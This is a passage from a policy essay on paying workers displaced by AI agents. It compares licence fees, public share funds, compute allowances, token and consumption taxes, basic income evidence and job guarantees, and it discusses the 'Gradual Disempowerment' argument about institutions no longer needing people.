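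A licence fee for agents would need to be large to replace much income. If 10,000 companies each update 200 supplier records a month by hand, the work takes about 1,000 full-time clerks and costs each company $500 a month. If agents took over and each company paid $50 a month into a fund for those clerks, each clerk would get about $6,000 a year. The companies would still save most of the $500.

Clerks have little legal leverage, because an employer normally owns what its staff produce at work, including their corrections to an agent. Even authors, who own their books, have had mixed success in getting paid for AI training. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay them $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, but only because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books it had bought was lawful. Workers would probably have to negotiate licence fees in their contracts,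 as Hollywood's actors did in 2023 when they won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital copies of themselves.

### Shares in the companies

Most people who lose work to agents will never have recorded anything, so other proposals give everyone a share. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill would require every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the government a 50% stake. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business first. The shares would go into a fund that could not sell them, but each year it could spend 5% of their average value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing and health care.

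Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American about $1,000 a year, Fortune reported. (Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a monthly figure instead.) Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 each. But the money would come from dividends, which the other shareholders would receive too, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the government to get $350 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, before costs. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

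*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, responds to worries about a crash by saying that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no money of its own because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the yearly payments would shrink, perhaps just when people had come to depend on them.

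Reason objects to government ownership on this scale and to the new rules for the technology industry that would come with it. Investors may also doubt that the tax would happen only once. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains that a surprise tax on existing wealth does little damage in theory, because people can't undo investments they have already made. The paper rejects such a tax in practice because a government that has imposed it once can do so again, and investors know this.

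They prefer a public fund that buys its shares with tax money. The fund would earn a modest return if AI disappoints. If AI takes over much of the economy, the fund would grow just as wage income and the tax on it fall. OpenAI also wants a public fund, which could hold shares in AI companies and in the businesses that use AI, but it did not settle where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund kept all of those shares, the public would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and half after 28.

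People could also hold the shares themselves. The United States already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic proposes opening these accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, so the accounts would need far larger deposits to replace anyone's wage.

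### A share of the computers

Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of computing power instead of cash, which they could use, sell or give away. In Restrepo's model of an economy where machines can do all work, most income goes to the owners of computers, so people given a share of the computers would receive part of that income. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy paper makes the related argument that access to AI is as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity.

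An allowance of computing capacity worth $1,000 a year for each of America's roughly 267 million adults would cost the government $267 billion a year, unless it required data centre owners to set the capacity aside. Many people would sell their allowance, and because the price of computing tends to fall, a fixed amount would bring in less money every year. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better. The practical difference from cash is that a town or a group of unemployed accountants could pool their allowances and run their own agents.

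### Whether to tax the agents

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. Tokens are the small units of text or data by which companies charge for their models. The rates are 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise with unemployment. Casar said that including both taxes would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token.

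Supporters of taxing tokens include Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, who says the current system pushes companies to replace people. According to OnLabor, a blog on labour law, he reasons that employers pay payroll tax on staff but can deduct what they spend on AI. Companies can deduct wages too, so for AI that they buy by the token, the difference is mainly the payroll tax. Employers pay 7.65% on most American wages, or $3.67 on a long office task that costs $48 by hand. A 3% tax on an agent that costs $36 for the same task would be $1.08. Casar's starting rates would therefore reduce AI's tax advantage without removing it.

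Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use, which Casar wants to tax. If an accounting firm pays a tax on its agents, it charges a bakery more, and the bakery charges its customers more. The tax builds up along the chain, and companies change how they work to avoid it, which leaves less output to share. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumer purchases, through an ordinary sales tax. The clerk's company would pay no tax on the agent that updates its 200 records, while someone who subscribes to a chatbot at home would pay. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit from the exemption, but the company had no say in the analysis.

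Casar replies that a tax on AI grows as AI takes jobs, while company profits may have nothing to do with AI. Some newer theory also supports taxing AI at work under certain conditions. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that, in their model, governments should introduce the tax only once office workers begin to consider manual jobs instead.

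Any such tax needs a workable definition of what is taxed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is harder to tax than a physical machine because it is intangible, moves easily and is built into other services. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments could tax tokens at the point of sale and audit companies' token counts. Models that anyone can download are harder to tax because nobody sells the tokens. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. That will be hard to prove when companies shrink by leaving posts unfilled, as American employers seem to have done in occupations exposed to AI.

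### What a levy could pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on the revenue from using AI models, for the government to redistribute. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, the tax on it would raise just over $2 billion a year, or about $8 for each American adult. Paying every adult $1,000 a year would take 39% of the whole industry's taxable revenue, even if that revenue were ten times Anthropic's.

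A dividend large enough for people to notice needs a much wider tax base. The table uses rough figures for the American economy in 2026 and ignores any effect of the tax on that base.

| What the government taxes | Size per year | Tax rate for $1,000 a year per adult | Tax rate for $1,000 a month per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion | 393% | 4,700% |
| All company profits | $4 trillion | 7% | 80% |
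| All consumer spending | $21 trillion | 1.3% | 15% |
| All national income | $31 trillion | 0.9% | 10% |

The monthly payment would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about three fifths of what the federal government now collects. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumer spending as wages decline, because people spend money whether it comes from work, shares or a government payment. Poorer households would still gain under a 15% tax. Someone who receives $12,000 and spends $40,000 pays $6,000 in tax and is $6,000 better off. Only people who spend more than about $80,000 a year would lose. In practice the rate would have to be considerably higher, since governments usually exempt large items such as rent and medical care.

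The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national value-added tax (a sales tax collected at each stage of production). Its federal government instead gets about three quarters of its tax revenue from taxes on labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), so a fall in wages would cut revenue just as more people needed help.

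Amodei has argued that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity, but growth won't do this unless tax systems change. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the 27 EU countries, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and schooling. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the government deficit grows by nearly 1% of GDP.

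A simplified version shows why. An economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes workers' income at 35% and capital income at 20%, which raises 29, and spends 25 of that on public services. Automation then raises production to 112 and reduces the workers' share to 55%. Revenue rises by 2.6 to 31.6, but if people want public services to grow with the economy, their cost rises by 3 to 28.

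The deficit shrinks by 1.5% of the economy if the government provides no more services than before, although voters in a richer country may not accept that. In a version of the model where foreigners own the extra capital, the deficit grows even without more services, because much of the income leaves the country untaxed. Countries that rent their agents from American companies have reason to worry about this. The model also leaves out any rise in unemployment, so it probably understates the strain on the budget if agents replace many people.

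### Cash, and whether people would still work

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Amodei wrote in June that a large part of the workforce would probably need lasting income support if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. A common objection is that people will stop working if they receive money without having to work for it.

In the largest American test so far, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the extra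 time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

People in the trial did not stop working. Their earnings fell by about an eighth of the $12,000 they received, and they kept the rest. The finding weakens the claim that cash lets people train or search for much better jobs. The participants were all aged 21 to 40. They also knew the money would end, and a permanent payment might reduce work more. The trial couldn't test what happens when everyone gets the money and pays the taxes that fund it. If agents did most office work, though, a small drop in hours would matter less and could leave more jobs for others.

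Casar calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" and says that Americans want to contribute. His bill would spend its tax revenue on a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, modelled on the one that employed millions of people during the Depression. The agency would give grants to cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as building, child care and elder care. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* lists the conditions, which include at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family leave.

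At $20 an hour plus benefits, such a job might cost $45,000 a year. The 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue would pay for about 45,000 of them. One percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost some $77 billion a year, so the programme depends on a steep rise in the tax rate or enormous growth in AI revenue. Other job guarantee bills start smaller. One, summarised by PolicyRisk, would offer work to every adult in up to 15 areas of high unemployment for up to three years.

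Government jobs programmes could employ people to build homes and look after old people. This work is clearly useful, which answers the common complaint that such programmes create pointless work, and an agent that works through a screen can't do it. But a 58-year-old accountant may not be able to lay bricks, and not everyone has the patience for care work. A job guarantee would suit some displaced supervisors, and others would need cash payments instead.

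### When institutions no longer need people's work

All these payments depend on a government continuing to make them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that it might stop. Companies and states serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and states need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike and officials can refuse orders, so an institution that treats them too badly stops functioning.

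If AI systems do the work, this pressure weakens even if the law stays the same. Companies that rely less on people grow faster, so others follow. Richer companies then have more influence over politics, and politicians who get their revenue from those companies have less reason to listen to voters. AI systems that write much of the news and entertainment also affect what people think about these changes. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and leave people unable to secure even their basic needs. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each company or government department makes the cheaper choice.

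Supervisors matter to this argument because they may be the only people an institution still needs. If a welfare office with 500 caseworkers receives an unlawful order to cut benefits, some of them will refuse, leak the order or work slowly. If agents handle the cases and five people supervise them, the government needs to find only five people willing to comply.

A population that was mostly out of work would have votes but would lack the allies that pensioners have. Critics can point out that pensioners mostly don't work, yet in many democracies they get generous support from the state. Pensioners have votes and the time to use them, but workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and nearly every pensioner has working relatives.

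States that live on oil revenue are the closest precedent for governments that don't need their people's taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and concluded in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and is still one, with its oil money saved in a public fund, so strong institutions can evidently survive this kind of wealth. But oil states still need people to run their ministries, police and armies, so they are only a partial precedent for what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

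AI could also give people more power. An agent working for a tenant or a patient can read a 200-page rule, find the mistake in a refusal and file the appeal the same afternoon. If everyone had had one, far more of Robodebt's victims might have contested their debts. But the department would have had agents too, with more computing power, and it could have designed the appeals process. These agents help most when a person with authority has to answer the appeal.

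The argument also assumes that AI replaces people almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI systems and to have plenty of work doing so. If they are right, the pressure on institutions weakens in some places but not others, and may still be strong in a particular government office.

### Income that a government can take away

Wage insurance, unemployment benefits and a basic income replace wages but give people little power. A parliament can cut them, and people who depend on them have no work to withhold in protest. Cash does help people turn down a bad job or spend time on politics. Kelly's bill and most of Anthropic's recommendations fall mainly into this group of proposals.

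Public ownership can do more, depending on who votes the shares. OpenAI's fund would give citizens a return. Sanders also wants them to have a veto, and his fund's seven board members could vote against decisions that would cause mass job losses. But the president would nominate those members and the Senate would confirm them, so the government of the day would control half of the AI industry. That government would also have a large income that didn't depend on its citizens' work, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Individual accounts would avoid this if each person could vote their own shares, although most small shareholders never vote.

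Proposals that keep people necessary come closest to answering the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Limiting how much work each supervisor checks requires more supervisors, and a shorter week spreads the same work over more people. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Requiring a human decision on appeals keeps people necessary inside government. All these measures cost money and may slow some services, and they are hard to justify if the people involved have no real authority. A job guarantee also keeps people in work, but they have little leverage if nobody loses revenue when they strike.

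Workers have the most leverage over any of these terms while companies still need them. The record companies gave in to the musicians because they had run short of new songs. If the musicians had waited until the companies could produce songs without them, a strike would have cost the companies nothing. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, the last people whose work machines can't do earn the most shortly before they lose those earnings. Accounts clerks who want a licence fee, or a limit on how many records they sign for, would have to ask while the company still needs them to make its payments.
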